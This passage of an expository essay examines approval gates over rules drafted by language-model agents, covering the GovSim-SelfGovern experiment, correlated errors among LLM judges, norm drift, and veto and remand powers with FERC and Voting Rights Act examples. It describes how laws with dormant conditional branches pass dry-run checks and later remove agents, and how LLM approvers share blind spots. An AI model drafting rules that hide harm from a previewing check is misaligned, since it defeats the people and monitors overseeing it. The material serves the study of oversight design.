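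Rehm ran each of eight language models in each lake five times with lawmaking and five times without. A run succeeded if it lasted all twelve rounds and nobody starved, even if the group had removed some members. In the abundant lake, lawmaking raised the success rate from 52.5 per cent (21 of 40 runs) to 75.0 per cent (30 of 40). This difference has a p-value of .035 on its own, but .211 after correction for the six comparisons Rehm made, so the benefit is uncertain even under abundance. Lawmaking brought no significant gain in the two poorer lakes. The success rate in the second lake was 5 per cent with and without laws, and in the third it was 2.5 per cent with laws and 0 per cent without.

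The agents often proposed laws that would have helped and then voted them down. Of 2,171 proposals that had passed the checker, they enacted 531, or about a quarter. They accepted 35.4 per cent of the laws that limited catches, but only 1.6 per cent of the laws that removed members when the dry run named at least one of them.

Rehm also tried three variations in the poorest lake. Extended reasoning before proposals and votes raised the success rate from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent, and all the successful groups had removed members. A starting treasury of 100 units produced the same rate, but ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. In the third variation, one agent could enact any valid law without a vote. All 131 valid proposals took effect, and 15 per cent of runs succeeded, which was not significantly better than majority rule. This agent also enacted slightly fewer laws per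 run, so the effect of removing the vote is unclear.

### The branch that did not run

Some of the laws that removed members had a better chance in the vote because they applied only under a condition, such as a very low fish stock, that was not true at the time. The dry run executed the law in the current state, so the branch that removed members never ran and the list of effects included no removals.

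In one run with extended reasoning, an agent on Qwen 3.5 122B proposed a law that set catch limits and, every round, recalculated which agents could stay. The preview showed all five agents as active. They adopted the law unanimously, and two rounds later it removed four of them. In another run, a welfare law topped up poor agents' savings without taking the money from the treasury, which breaks the rule that resources must balance. It passed its dry run because no agent was then poor enough to receive anything. The checker could stop the payments only because it examined the law again each time the law ran.

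To test how much the preview mattered, Rehm took one conservation law from a run and put versions of it to the eight models outside the game. When the threshold for the removal was above the current stock, the dry run showed the removal and named the victim, and the models voted yes on 8.3 per cent of individual ballots. When the threshold was below the current stock, the removal was deferred and the ballot showed no effects, and they voted yes on 54.7 per cent. Seven of the eight models were more favourable to the deferred removal, while GPT-5.4 Nano rejected almost everything in both cases.

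For comparison, Rehm wrote a harmless version of the law that raised the selected agent's catch limit instead of removing the agent. It received 60.1 per cent when the effect was immediate and 63.0 per cent when it was deferred. The harmful version received about 52 percentage points less than the harmless one when the preview included the victim's name, but only 8 points less when the branch was dormant.

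Most voters had noticed the removal. The one-sentence summary on the ballot mentioned it, and two thirds of the voters who saw this summary with a deferred removal mentioned it in their reasons. Rehm then replaced the summary with the complete source code, where the line that removes the agent is easy to see, and 80 per cent mentioned the removal. The code made voters more cautious about every version. Approval fell from 12.3 to 4.2 per cent with a named victim and from 74.3 to 35.4 per cent with a deferred removal, so voters still approved the deferred removal about eight times as often.

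A second set of ballots separated the name from the timing:

| Ballots in favour | Removal takes effect at once | Removal deferred |
|---|---|---|
| Victim not named | 15.0% | 55.0% |
| Victim named | 9.3% | 33.0% |

Timing made more difference than the name, which mattered mainly when the voter was at risk. The name lowered approval of a deferred removal from 53.8 to 15.3 per cent if the law would remove the voter, but only from 56.1 to 50.6 per cent if it would remove someone else.

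Some of the preference for deferral may be reasonable. A law that removes an agent only if the stock collapses may never remove anyone, so it is less harmful than one that removes an agent immediately. In the full games, the agents enacted 66 laws whose conditions for removal had not been met at the time of the vote. Only 24 of those laws were in runs where members were later removed. A careful voter could have considered that the removal might never happen, but the ballots don't show whether the models did.

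In GovSim-SelfGovern, the checker decides only whether a law is valid, and the agents who will live under the law ratify it. The experiment is therefore evidence about how the information shown to reviewers affects their decisions, but it does not test an outside approver. An outsider would not fear for its place in the group, so adding a name to the preview might affect it less. The outsider could still give too little weight to a future harm, as the voters did when the victim was someone else.

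An approver could reduce the problem by deliberately choosing the states for the dry run. Rehm notes that a law written as code can be previewed against a hypothetical state. If a law mentions a stock of 10, the approver can run it once with the stock above 10 and once with it below. But ten independent conditions produce 1,024 combinations, and a law may cause trouble only after several rounds or in combination with another law. Software operators have run into the same limit when rule files passed validation and then failed in use.

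### Related legislatures of language models

Rehm compares GovSim-SelfGovern with three other systems. Law in Silico develops a machine-readable body of law, but specialised legislators write it and the governed agents do not ratify it. In NomicLaw, agents propose rules, justify them and vote, but nothing executes the rules, so a dry run could not test them. AgentCity is a constitutional design for economies of software agents, based on the separation of powers, but by Rehm's account it reports no completed evaluation.

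### Drift through separate approvals

All four checks can be applied to one proposal at a time, so they can miss damage that no single proposal causes. Dell'Anna and colleagues warn that revising norms one by one can improve each of them and still make the combination worse. Suppose two norms classify the same four out of ten journeys correctly. After separate revisions, one norm classifies the first five journeys correctly and the other the last five. Each has improved from four to five, but no journey is now classified correctly by both.

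Changes can also accumulate. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018), in *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, call a revision a relaxation if the new norms forbid only part of what the old ones forbade. They note that if every revised norm relaxes the one it replaces, the whole set becomes more relaxed. Successive relaxations therefore never cancel out, and the only open question is how much they have loosened the rules in total.

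The building shows how this can defeat a sensible approver. Suppose the log contains 100 moments when a room was dangerously full, and the original capacity rule gave a warning at every one. The fire officer can do without a fifth of these warnings but no more. The approver therefore replays the log for each proposal and refuses any change that would remove more than a fifth of the warnings the current rule gives. One after another, the agents propose the three exceptions that a list of refusals could miss:

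| Exception | Warnings before | Warnings after | Loss against the current rule | Loss against the original rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During a meeting | 100 | 82 | 18% | 18% |
| While agents wait for a meeting | 82 | 67 | 18% | 33% |
| Just after a meeting | 67 | 54 | 19% | 46% |

Every exception passes because none removes more than a fifth of the warnings left at the time. Together they remove 46 of the original 100, more than twice what the officer can accept. If each change removed exactly a fifth of the remaining warnings, ten changes would leave about 11 per cent (0.8¹⁰) of the original number.

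If the approver measures every proposal against the original rule, it accepts the first exception and refuses the second, which would bring the loss to 33 per cent. It also refuses the third, which even without the second would reduce the warnings from 82 to 69, a loss of 31 per cent from the original. The approver can do this with its existing test if it has a saved copy of the original rule and the log.

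The original rule may itself be wrong. Dell'Anna and colleagues describe a ten-kilometre road with a speed limit of 15 km/h, whose designer wants no car to stay on it for more than 35 minutes. A car driving at the limit takes 40 minutes. Raising the limit to 20 km/h cuts this to 30, which meets the designer's goal, but an approver that always defended the old limit would block the change. The group needs a way to replace the baseline, but as a separate decision that considers all the changes since the last baseline was set. If each approval automatically became the new baseline, the three exceptions would pass again.

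## How far a second approval reduces mistakes

Both the collective that drafts and votes on a rule and the approver above it sometimes approve bad rules and reject good ones. How much the approver helps depends on how often each errs and whether they err on the same proposals.

### Two tests in a row

The collective and the approver work like two tests that a proposal must pass in turn. Each test has two pass rates, one for good proposals and one for bad ones. A good proposal is one that would leave the system better off, though nobody knows for certain whether it would when it is being reviewed.

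Suppose a fraction g of all proposals are good, and the collective passes a fraction a of the good ones and b of the bad ones. The approver then passes a fraction c of the good proposals that reach it and d of the bad ones. The share of bad rules among those adopted is:

```
without the approver:   (1 − g)·b / [ g·a + (1 − g)·b ]
with the approver:      (1 − g)·b·d / [ g·a·c + (1 − g)·b·d ]
```

Suppose 700 of 1,000 proposals are good. If the collective passes 90 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the bad ones, 630 good and 60 bad proposals remain, so 8.7 per cent of the adopted rules would be bad. If an approver with the same pass rates then reviews them, and its mistakes are independent of the collective's, 567 good rules and 12 bad ones remain, and the bad share falls to 2.1 per cent.

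The approver has stopped 48 bad rules and 63 good ones. The gate is therefore worth having only if a bad rule does more than 63/48, or about 1.3 times, as much harm as a good rule does good. The effort of reviewing raises this threshold further. A rule that could trap people in a fire easily exceeds it, but a clumsy rule about early arrivals may not.

This break-even ratio depends on the collective as well as the approver, and a gate is harder to justify when the collective makes fewer mistakes. If a better collective passed only 5 per cent of bad proposals, 15 would reach the approver, which would stop 12 of them. The approver would still block 63 good ones, so the ratio would rise to 63/12, or 5.25.

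The model is crude because it treats all bad rules as equally harmful and assumes that drafters never improve and resubmit a rejected proposal. It also assumes that drafters would submit the same proposals without a gate, and that the approver reads the last proposal as carefully as the first.

### Both approvals, or either one

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz (1986) compare organisations that choose projects through a hierarchy, in which two evaluators must both approve a project, with those that use a polyarchy, in which either evaluator can accept it alone. The hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones. An approval gate is a hierarchy in this sense. A right to take a rejected proposal to another body that could adopt it would create a polyarchy.

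With the pass rates from the example and independent mistakes, the arrangements compare as follows:

| Who must approve | Good rules adopted | Bad rules adopted | Bad share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body | 630 | 60 | 8.7% |
| Both of two bodies | 567 | 12 | 2.1% |
| Either of two bodies | 693 | 108 | 13.5% |
| At least two of three bodies | 680 | 31 | 4.4% |

Letting either body approve adds 63 good rules and 48 bad ones to what one body would adopt, while requiring both approvals removes the same numbers. The better choice therefore depends on the same ratio as before. If the harm of a bad rule is more than 1.3 times the benefit of a good one, it is better to require both approvals. Otherwise, it is better to accept either. With two equally good bodies, letting one decide alone is never the best choice, except that it saves a review.

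In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) work out how large a committee should be and how much agreement it should require when each further evaluation takes resources. In the table, a committee of three bodies that requires two approvals adopts more good rules and fewer bad ones than a single body does. Neither arrangement of two bodies can do both. But the committee needs up to three reviews of every proposal, and the figures again assume that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated.

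### When both miss the same thing

Suppose instead that the approver shares the collective's blind spots and passes 48 of the 60 bad proposals that reach it (80 per cent), while still blocking 63 good ones. The gate then stops only 12 bad proposals, the bad share falls only from 8.7 to 7.8 per cent, and the break-even ratio rises to 5.25.

This can happen even if the two have no common origin. Suppose 225 of the 300 bad proposals are so obvious that nobody would pass them, and the other 75 are subtle enough to fool any reviewer 80 per cent of the time. The collective passes 60 of the subtle ones, which is 20 per cent of all the bad proposals, as before. The approver then passes 80 per cent of those 60, or 48. An approver that catches four out of five bad rules in a random sample may catch only one in five of those it receives, because the collective has already removed the obvious ones.

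Researchers usually express shared mistakes as an error correlation, which is 0 if two reviewers err independently and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. If the collective and the approver would each pass 20 per cent of all bad proposals and their error correlation is r, the approver passes a fraction 0.2 + 0.8r of the bad proposals that the collective has passed. At a correlation of 0.75, the approver passes 80 per cent of them.

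The ratio of 5.25 assumes that the approver and the collective share false approvals but not false rejections. If the correlation were 0.75 for good proposals as well, the approver would block only about 16 of the 630 good ones, because it would tend to approve what the collective approved. The ratio would then fall back to 16/12, or about 1.3. Such a gate would block about a quarter as many bad proposals and a quarter as many good ones as an independent gate, for the same number of reviews.

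### How often language models err together

An organisation that drafts rules with a language model may well use another language model to approve them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes by comparing several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, each question had three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrongly would choose the same option a third of the time by chance. They chose the same one 60 per cent of the time. This comparison slightly exaggerates the problem, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

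Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure of similarity. A more capable approver may therefore make fewer errors, but the errors it does make may be more like the drafter's.

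Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade the others' answers. A model with no answer key marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given that answer itself, which in a gate would be a false approval.

Adding more approvers of the same kind helps little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The average correlation between the models' errors, r, was 0.39. A standard formula for k judges, k / [1 + (k − 1)r], gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas independence would imply 99.99 per cent.

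Kohli counted a judge as wrong whenever it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, and deliberately included items that had divided them, so some of these "errors" are defensible minority readings. But items on which people disagreed did not account for most of the effect, and by the same formula the human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset.

Several of Kohli's models are now old, but newer ones do no better. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. When one model was wrong about a pair, a second model was also wrong roughly 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 8 per cent if their errors had been independent. Errors were at least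 as strongly correlated among frontier models from different companies as among three Google models.

Mistakes in the reference answers could cause part of this overlap. When a reference answer is wrong, every judge that chose correctly counts as wrong on the same pair. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random errors to the reference answers made little difference for a panel of smaller models, but those models erred on more than a third of the pairs. A few wrong reference answers could matter much more for judges that err on one pair in twelve.

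Putting these correlations into the earlier example gives an idea of what they could cost. The table keeps the loss of good rules at 63, as in the calculation that gave 5.25:

| Error correlation | Where Hossain and colleagues found it | Bad rules left, out of 60 | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (full independence) | 12 | 1.3 |
| 0.07 | A frontier model and a small open model | 15 | 1.4 |
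| 0.21 | Judges built on five small open models | 22 | 1.7 |
| 0.56 | Three frontier models from different companies | 39 | 3.0 |

These are illustrations rather than forecasts, because choosing the better of two answers differs from approving a rule. Nobody seems to have measured the correlation between a drafter and an approver of norms.

### Where shared mistakes come from

Software engineers ran into this problem with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system follows the majority of their outputs. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this method with 27 programmers and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

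In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents. They gave the agents the original specification, for a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They then ran a million random inputs through the 48 programs that passed an entry test. Two or more programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

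Most of the faulty programs had the same bug. Two of the launch conditions depend on the smallest circle containing three given points. Many agents instead computed the circle through all three, which is larger if the points are nearly in a line. Some other failures happened because the specification was ambiguous about how to compare angles. Different companies' agents, writing in different programming languages, made the same mistakes because they had all read the same specification and found the same passages difficult.

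Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. But one very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounted for more than half of the single-program average, and any two sound programs could outvote it. No group of three failed more than 419 times, though a group could not outvote the circle bug when two of its members shared it. A second opinion is better at removing mistakes peculiar to one drafter than mistakes that drafters have in common.

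Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar limit across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among three or five programs achieved only 43 or 44 per cent of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30 per cent when all the programs came from one model.

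### Models that review their own kind

In another experiment, which resembles a gate more closely, one model solves a problem and another accepts or rejects the solution. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models this way on nine sets of problems, from Sudoku to factual questions. They measured what a reviewer adds as the share of correct solutions among those it accepts, minus the share among all the solutions it sees. By this measure, the independent approver in the example with 1,000 proposals adds 6.6 percentage points, and the one that passes 80 per cent of the remaining bad proposals adds 0.9.

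Review helped least when models checked their own solutions and most when they checked those of a different model family. Reviewers accepted more wrong solutions when the two models' solutions were more alike. Training models to reason made them better at reviewing other families, but when they reviewed their own solutions, they accepted more wrong ones and rejected fewer correct ones. A model that approves its own drafts is thus lenient towards both correct and wrong drafts, which puts it somewhere between the two cases of shared blind spots above.

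Lu and colleagues suggest that strong models gain little from self-review partly because they already check their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 per cent of outputs from one recent model family. As in the case of the better collective, the drafter has already removed the mistakes it can detect.

Similar models also tend to rate each other's answers more highly. Qwen2.5-72B, a judge tested by Goel and colleagues, marked 71 per cent of the answers from a smaller model in its own family as correct, but only 67 per cent of those from a more accurate Llama model. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared how different judges treated the same candidate, with no judge seeing its own output. In all four families tested, a candidate received between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge of its own family than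 from the others. Much of this difference was associated with how predictable the text was to the judge, so a draft may gain an advantage just from being worded the way the approver would have worded it.

Hiding the author's name doesn't stop models from favouring their own output. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every model in a test on medical questions ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and that withholding the names removed only about 8 per cent of the bias. But *Play Favorites* (2025) finds that while GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly prefer their own output, two weaker Claude models show almost no such preference, and Llama 3 8B shows the opposite bias.

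### Making the approver more independent

A designer can give the approver different information, use a different model, or ask it a different question.

Withholding information from a reviewer achieves little on its own. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them under several conditions. A review in a fresh session, without the conversation that had produced the piece, did better than a repeated review in the old session, but not significantly better than a single review there. The fresh review found an average of 1.4 of the five errors in each piece. The study was small, and its sole author had to discard some of the data because its origin was doubtful.

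The fresh reviewer in that study knew nothing that the drafter didn't. In the two-room building, an approver that has read only the agents' complaints and their draft is in the same position, and may well agree that the capacity limit is a nuisance. An approver that also has the fire officer's floor plan can see a danger that no voter could. The missile program experiment supports this, since everyone who works from the same specification faces the same ambiguities. An approver should therefore have its own source of information about what the rules are for, rather than rely on the drafters' summary.

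A different model helps if it is both different enough and accurate enough. The pairs with a correlation of only 0.07 combined a frontier model with a small one that was right about two thirds of the time. Suppose such a small model acted as the approver in the example, passing 66 per cent of good proposals and 34 per cent of bad ones, with fully independent errors. It would leave 20 bad rules, about half as many as the frontier approver with a correlation of 0.56. But it would also block 214 good ones, and the break-even ratio would be 5.4. Such a model might be more useful for flagging proposals for closer review than for vetoing them.

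Asking the reviewer a different question can be easier than finding a different model. Lu and colleagues found that reviewers helped more on logical and mathematical problems than on factual ones. A Sudoku solution is easy to check even for someone who could not have found it, whereas checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as supplying it. The collective has already answered "Is this a good rule?" with whatever knowledge it had, so the reviewer could instead be asked "Is there a state in which this rule lets six agents into a room without a violation?", which is more like checking a Sudoku solution.

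In the norm-synthesis experiments, the Oracle blocked deletions of the capacity limit that the voters had approved. It did so because it checked for something different from what the voters did, although its test was far simpler than their simulation.

A narrow check of this kind can also block fewer good proposals. If an invariant caught half of the 60 bad rules and blocked none of the good ones, it would leave 30 bad rules, more than the independent approver would, but the only burden it added would be the effort of running it. A broader review could then focus on harms that no invariant describes.

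A group can estimate any approver's independence by testing the approver on proposals whose faults it already knows. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted sample like this to find which mistakes a panel of judges shares. To test an approval gate, the group should first put the faulty proposals to the collective, then give the approver only those that pass, because those are the ones the approver will have to catch.

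## What the approver may do with a proposal, and how proposers respond

The simplest power an approver can have is to accept or reject a proposed rule as it stands, which is all the Oracle had. Some approvers can remand a proposal, which means sending it back to the proposers with reasons. Others can amend the text and put their own version into force. The approver's powers affect the group's final rules even if the approver never misjudges a proposal, because proposers who know what it can do will draft accordingly.

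### What a drafter can get past a veto

Suppose the agents in a larger building want to exceed the room limits during meetings. The current rule allows 0 extra agents. The fire officer, who must approve any change, thinks 4 would be best, while the agents who draft the rules want 10. Each side prefers whichever rule is closer to its own number.

An officer who can only accept or reject a proposal compares it with the current rule. If the current limit is 0 and the officer's ideal is 4, the officer finds a limit of 8 no worse than the current one, because both are four away from that ideal. The drafters, whose own ideal is 10, know this, so they propose 8 and the officer accepts it. They end up two away from their ideal instead of ten, while the officer is as well off as before.

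The economists Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked this out for local budget referendums. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget and wants it to be as large as possible. The voters can only say yes or no, and if most of them say no, a fallback budget applies. Romer and Rosenthal call the official the agenda setter, and they show that a worse fallback lets the setter obtain a larger budget. The building works the same way:

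| Extra agents allowed now | What the drafters can get | Distance from the officer's ideal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 (no change) | 0 |
| 6 | 6 (no change) | 2 |

In the last row, the rule stays at 6 because the officer wants a lower limit but cannot propose one, and the drafters want a higher limit but cannot get it approved.

Although it looks paradoxical, Romer and Rosenthal find that most voters may be better off if the official can impose some tax without asking them. In the building, if the officer lets the agents admit 2 extra without approval, a refusal leaves the limit at 2 instead of 0, and the most the drafters can get falls from 8 to 6. Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing their model in Oregon, where a school board needed a referendum only for spending above a legal limit. The limit depended on the district's spending in 1916, so it varied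 widely between districts and no superintendent could change it.

The result assumes one vote, no rival proposal and a setter who knows what the voters will accept. An officer who deals with the same drafters every week might refuse 8 now to get better offers later. A second group of drafters could propose 5 and win. Uncertainty about the officer's ideal also helps the officer. Suppose the drafters think it is equally likely to be 3 or 4. An officer with an ideal of 3 would accept nothing above 6. Proposing 8 would then produce 8 half the time and 0 the other half, an average of six away from what the drafters want. Proposing 6 would always succeed and leave them four away, so they propose 6. An approver may therefore gain by not revealing exactly what it will accept, although the people who live under the rules would probably want to know.

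In the version with full knowledge, the drafters never propose anything the officer would reject, so the officer never rejects anything. The veto still changes the rule from 10 to 8, so a rejection rate of zero doesn't mean the gate has no effect.

### Amendment and the incentive to do research

An officer who can amend proposals sets the limit at 4, whatever the drafters propose. This is better for the officer if the officer knows that 4 is the right number, but it becomes difficult when somebody still has to find that out.

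In *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees* (1987), Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel asked why a legislature would agree to vote on a committee's bill without amending it. In their model, a bill's effects are uncertain unless the committee puts effort into studying them. If the whole legislature can amend the bill, it will use whatever the committee reveals to move the bill towards its own ideal. The committee then gains less from its research, and it also has a reason to slant its report, which the other legislators know and allow for. If they give up the right to amend, the committee can get a bill closer to its own wishes, so it is more willing to do the research. The legislature can also be better off, provided the committee's preferences are close to its own.

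Suppose the drafters spend a week measuring how fast agents leave the building through each exit, and find that 7 extra agents would be safe. The officer knows they would have liked to report a high number whatever they found, so he or she sets the limit at 5. Next time the drafters may not bother to measure. This argument assumes that research takes a lot of work and that the officer cannot check it. If the officer can repeat the measurement in a dry run, the drafters can't exaggerate much, and the case for giving up the power to amend is weaker.

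*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a superior and a subordinate each put effort into learning about the available projects. A superior who has learned enough picks the project they prefer. Otherwise, the superior approves what an informed subordinate recommends, because their interests overlap enough to make this better than doing nothing. The subordinate then has real authority, although the superior formally makes the decision.

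A superior who investigates more therefore gives the subordinate less reason to investigate. Suppose the fire officer studies a fifth of the proposals well enough to decide alone. The drafters research a share of proposals equal to the chance that their version will stand, which is 80 per cent. If each side chooses which proposals to study independently, at least one side is informed about 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 84 per cent of them. If the officer studies half, the drafters also cut their share to half, and the figure falls to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75 per cent. More decisions go the way the officer prefers, but more are also made without research by either side. This follows only if drafters care mainly about getting their own version adopted. Drafters who had to submit a measurement with every proposal would do the research anyway.

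### Remand and American electricity standards

Remand lies between a plain veto and amendment. The officer might return the proposal for 8 with a note that the east exit is too narrow for that many, and the drafters, who know the rooms, might respond by moving large meetings to the west side. Such a reason gives the drafters information they lacked. But if the note includes the highest number the officer would accept, the drafters know exactly what to ask for. The old rule also stays in force while they redraft, so whichever side it hurts more is under more pressure to give way.

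The United States uses remand for the rules that keep its high-voltage electricity network running. The industry drafts and votes on these reliability standards through the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) decides whether they take effect. Section 824o of *Title 16* of the U.S. Code lets FERC approve a standard that is just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest. FERC must give due weight to NERC's technical expertise, but it may not defer to NERC on how a standard affects competition. If FERC disapproves of any part of a standard, it must send the standard back to NERC and cannot rewrite it itself.

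FERC can, however, order NERC to submit a new or modified standard that deals with "a specific matter". This power addresses the case in the last row of the table, where the officer wants a lower limit but no drafter will propose one. FERC can also propose changes to NERC's rules of procedure, so the law gives it more control over how the industry makes standards than over their text.

In 2006 FERC used these powers on the first batch of 107 standards. It proposed to approve 83 and make them mandatory, while ordering significant improvements to many of them, partly to carry out the recommendations of a report on a blackout. It left the other 24 pending until it had more information and remanded none. Counting only rejections would therefore miss FERC's dissatisfaction with many of the standards. Approving a flawed standard and ordering a better one makes sense when the alternative is no binding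 standard. But once the flawed version is in force, the industry has less reason to replace it quickly.

The power to order a standard also depends on the industry's cooperation. By 2010, FERC was worried that voters in NERC's ballots could block a standard FERC had ordered. It insisted that NERC had to comply with its orders, not merely consider them during drafting. *When Should the FERC Defer to the NERC*, an article about the conflict, recounts that FERC found NERC ignoring some of its orders and carrying out others too slowly. The statute sets no deadline for NERC's answer to a remand or an order. The charge of slowness came from FERC, one side of the dispute, so it is weak evidence of how long a standard normally takes.

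Another question in the article is how detailed an order on a specific matter may be. Suppose FERC wants power companies to inspect a piece of equipment more often. If it can order a standard that requires inspection every six months, it has in effect written the rule, and NERC's members may see little point in debating it. If it can only tell NERC to address inspections, the industry still decides what the standard requires and may choose the weakest version FERC would accept. A power to remand can thus work almost like a power to amend or a plain veto, depending on how specific the approver's instructions are allowed to be.

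### Federal approval of voting rules

Much more evidence comes from Section 5 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965. In parts of the United States, mainly in the South, officials had kept Black citizens from voting, and when a court struck down one method, they often adopted another. Section 5 required these places to get federal approval, called preclearance, before changing any voting rule, from electoral district maps to polling place locations.

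A formula in Section 4 determined which places were covered. According to the Department of Justice's *About Section 5 Of The Voting Rights Act*, the original formula covered a place if it had used a literacy test or similar device and if fewer than half of its voting-age residents were registered in November 1964 or voted in that month's presidential election. Congress later added similar conditions for 1968 and 1972. By 2006 the requirement applied to all or nearly all of nine states and to parts of seven others.

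A covered state or locality had to prove that a change had neither the purpose nor the effect of discriminating. It could ask a federal court in Washington to approve the change, but more than 99 per cent of changes went to the Department of Justice instead. If the department did not object within 60 days, the change was approved by default. The department could not amend a proposal. If it objected, the old rule stayed in force, and officials could keep it, submit a different change or go to the court. Officials usually could not keep an old district map after a census, because its districts' populations had become too unequal to be legal. If their new map was refused, they normally had to draw another.

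The Supreme Court gradually defined what the department could refuse. According to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights report *Voting Rights Enforcement & Reauthorization* (2006), the Court decided in 1976 that a change had a forbidden effect only if it left minority voters worse off than before. Apart from the question of purpose, the department therefore had to accept anything no worse than the current rule, as the fire officer does. In 1995 the Court found that the department had exceeded Section 5 by objecting to a Georgia map under a policy of maximising the number of majority-minority districts. The department had used its veto to seek more, like an approver in the model who refuses 8 in the hope of getting 4.

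Two later rulings narrowed the test further. In 1997 the Court ruled that the department could not refuse a change for violating another part of the Act. In 2000 it decided that a discriminatory purpose counted only if officials meant to make minority voters worse off, so a map designed to preserve existing discrimination could pass. Congress reversed the second ruling in 2006.

### A refusal rate below one in a thousand

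The Commission found that the department objected to 5.5 per cent of submitted changes from 1965 to 1974, 1.2 per cent from 1975 to 1982, and 1.0 per cent from 1982 to 1994. From 1995 to 2004, it objected to 134 of 148,552 changes, or 0.09 per cent.

The objection rate fell early on because submissions grew rapidly. The number of submissions that drew an objection rose from 24 a year in the first period to 66 in the second, but their share of all submissions fell from 14.2 to 3.1 per cent. (Each submission may contain several changes.) Many officials ignored the law at first, and they submitted only 729 changes in the first five years. Later court rulings made clear that even minor changes needed approval. The high early rate therefore reflects an incomplete set of proposals, because a gate's records omit changes that were never submitted.

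The decline after 1995 was different. Submissions hardly fell, from roughly 16,000 changes a year to 15,000, but objections dropped from an average of 161 changes a year to 13. A low rate like this can have several causes, and each would also show up elsewhere:

| Possible cause | What else one would expect |
|---|---|
| Deterrence | Officials soften their drafts, withdraw some after questions, and adopt harsher rules if the gate disappears |
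| Rubber-stamping | Reviews are cursory, and an independent check finds harmful changes among those approved |
| Mostly harmless submissions | Similar places without a gate adopt about as few harmful changes |

Most submissions were routine. The Department of Justice's *Section 5 Changes by Type and Year* (2002) lists 358,177 changes up to 2000. Changes to polling places, changes to precincts, and annexations made up about 60 per cent, and new district maps only 2 per cent. Most polling place moves presumably have ordinary reasons, although officials can move one to keep people from voting.

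This helps to explain why the objection rate was low, but not why it fell. District maps made up 2.0 per cent of changes in both the 1980s and the 1990s, while changes in the method of election, such as a switch from district to citywide seats, rose from 3.3 to 4.5 per cent. The mix of changes was therefore becoming slightly more consequential just before objections almost disappeared. The Commission found low objection rates for every type of change. Officials may have proposed fewer harmful changes of each type, but the types of change alone are not enough to establish this.

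The narrower legal test is a more obvious explanation for the drop, which began in the year of the Georgia ruling. The Commission lists it as one possible explanation. Others are that officials adopted fewer discriminatory changes, that the department relaxed its enforcement, or that improper objections had inflated the earlier figures. Comparing refusal rates over time makes sense only if the approver applied the same test throughout. To correct for changes in the test, researchers could work out how many of the objections from before 1995 would have survived the later rulings.

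### Proposals that vanished before a decision

Deterrence shows up least in a count of objections. In 2005 Georgia's legislature passed a resolution that its new congressional map had to meet the Section 5 standard. It kept the Black share of the voting-age population almost unchanged in the districts that had elected Black members, so the department had nothing to object to. The voting-rights lawyer Laughlin McDonald told Congress that Section 5 had nevertheless shaped the map. This is plausible, but the resolution does not show what the legislature would have drawn without Section 5.

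Some proposals changed after submission. *Statement of Kristen Clarke* (2021), Senate testimony by the then head of the department's Civil Rights Division, describes a case from Alaska. In May 2008 the state asked to merge several precincts and polling places, some of them in areas with many Alaska Native voters. The department approved one change. For the others, it asked for maps, the state's reasons and evidence that the state had consulted the people affected. Less than three weeks later, the state withdrew the remaining proposals. The department never objected, so the case would not appear in the objection rate.

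Clarke also tells how South Carolina defended a photo identification law in the Washington court. Neither the court nor the department could amend the law, but during the trial state officials reinterpreted it to get it approved, making an exception for voters who faced a reasonable obstacle to getting identification. The court then made this interpretation a condition of its approval.

Luis Fraga and Maria Lizet Ocampo of Stanford University tried to count such cases by looking for changes that officials withdrew, replaced or stopped pursuing after the department had asked for more information. For 1990–2005 they found 855, compared with 792 changes stopped by objections. Clarke cites their finding that from 1999 to 2005 these requests stopped more than six times as many changes as objections did.

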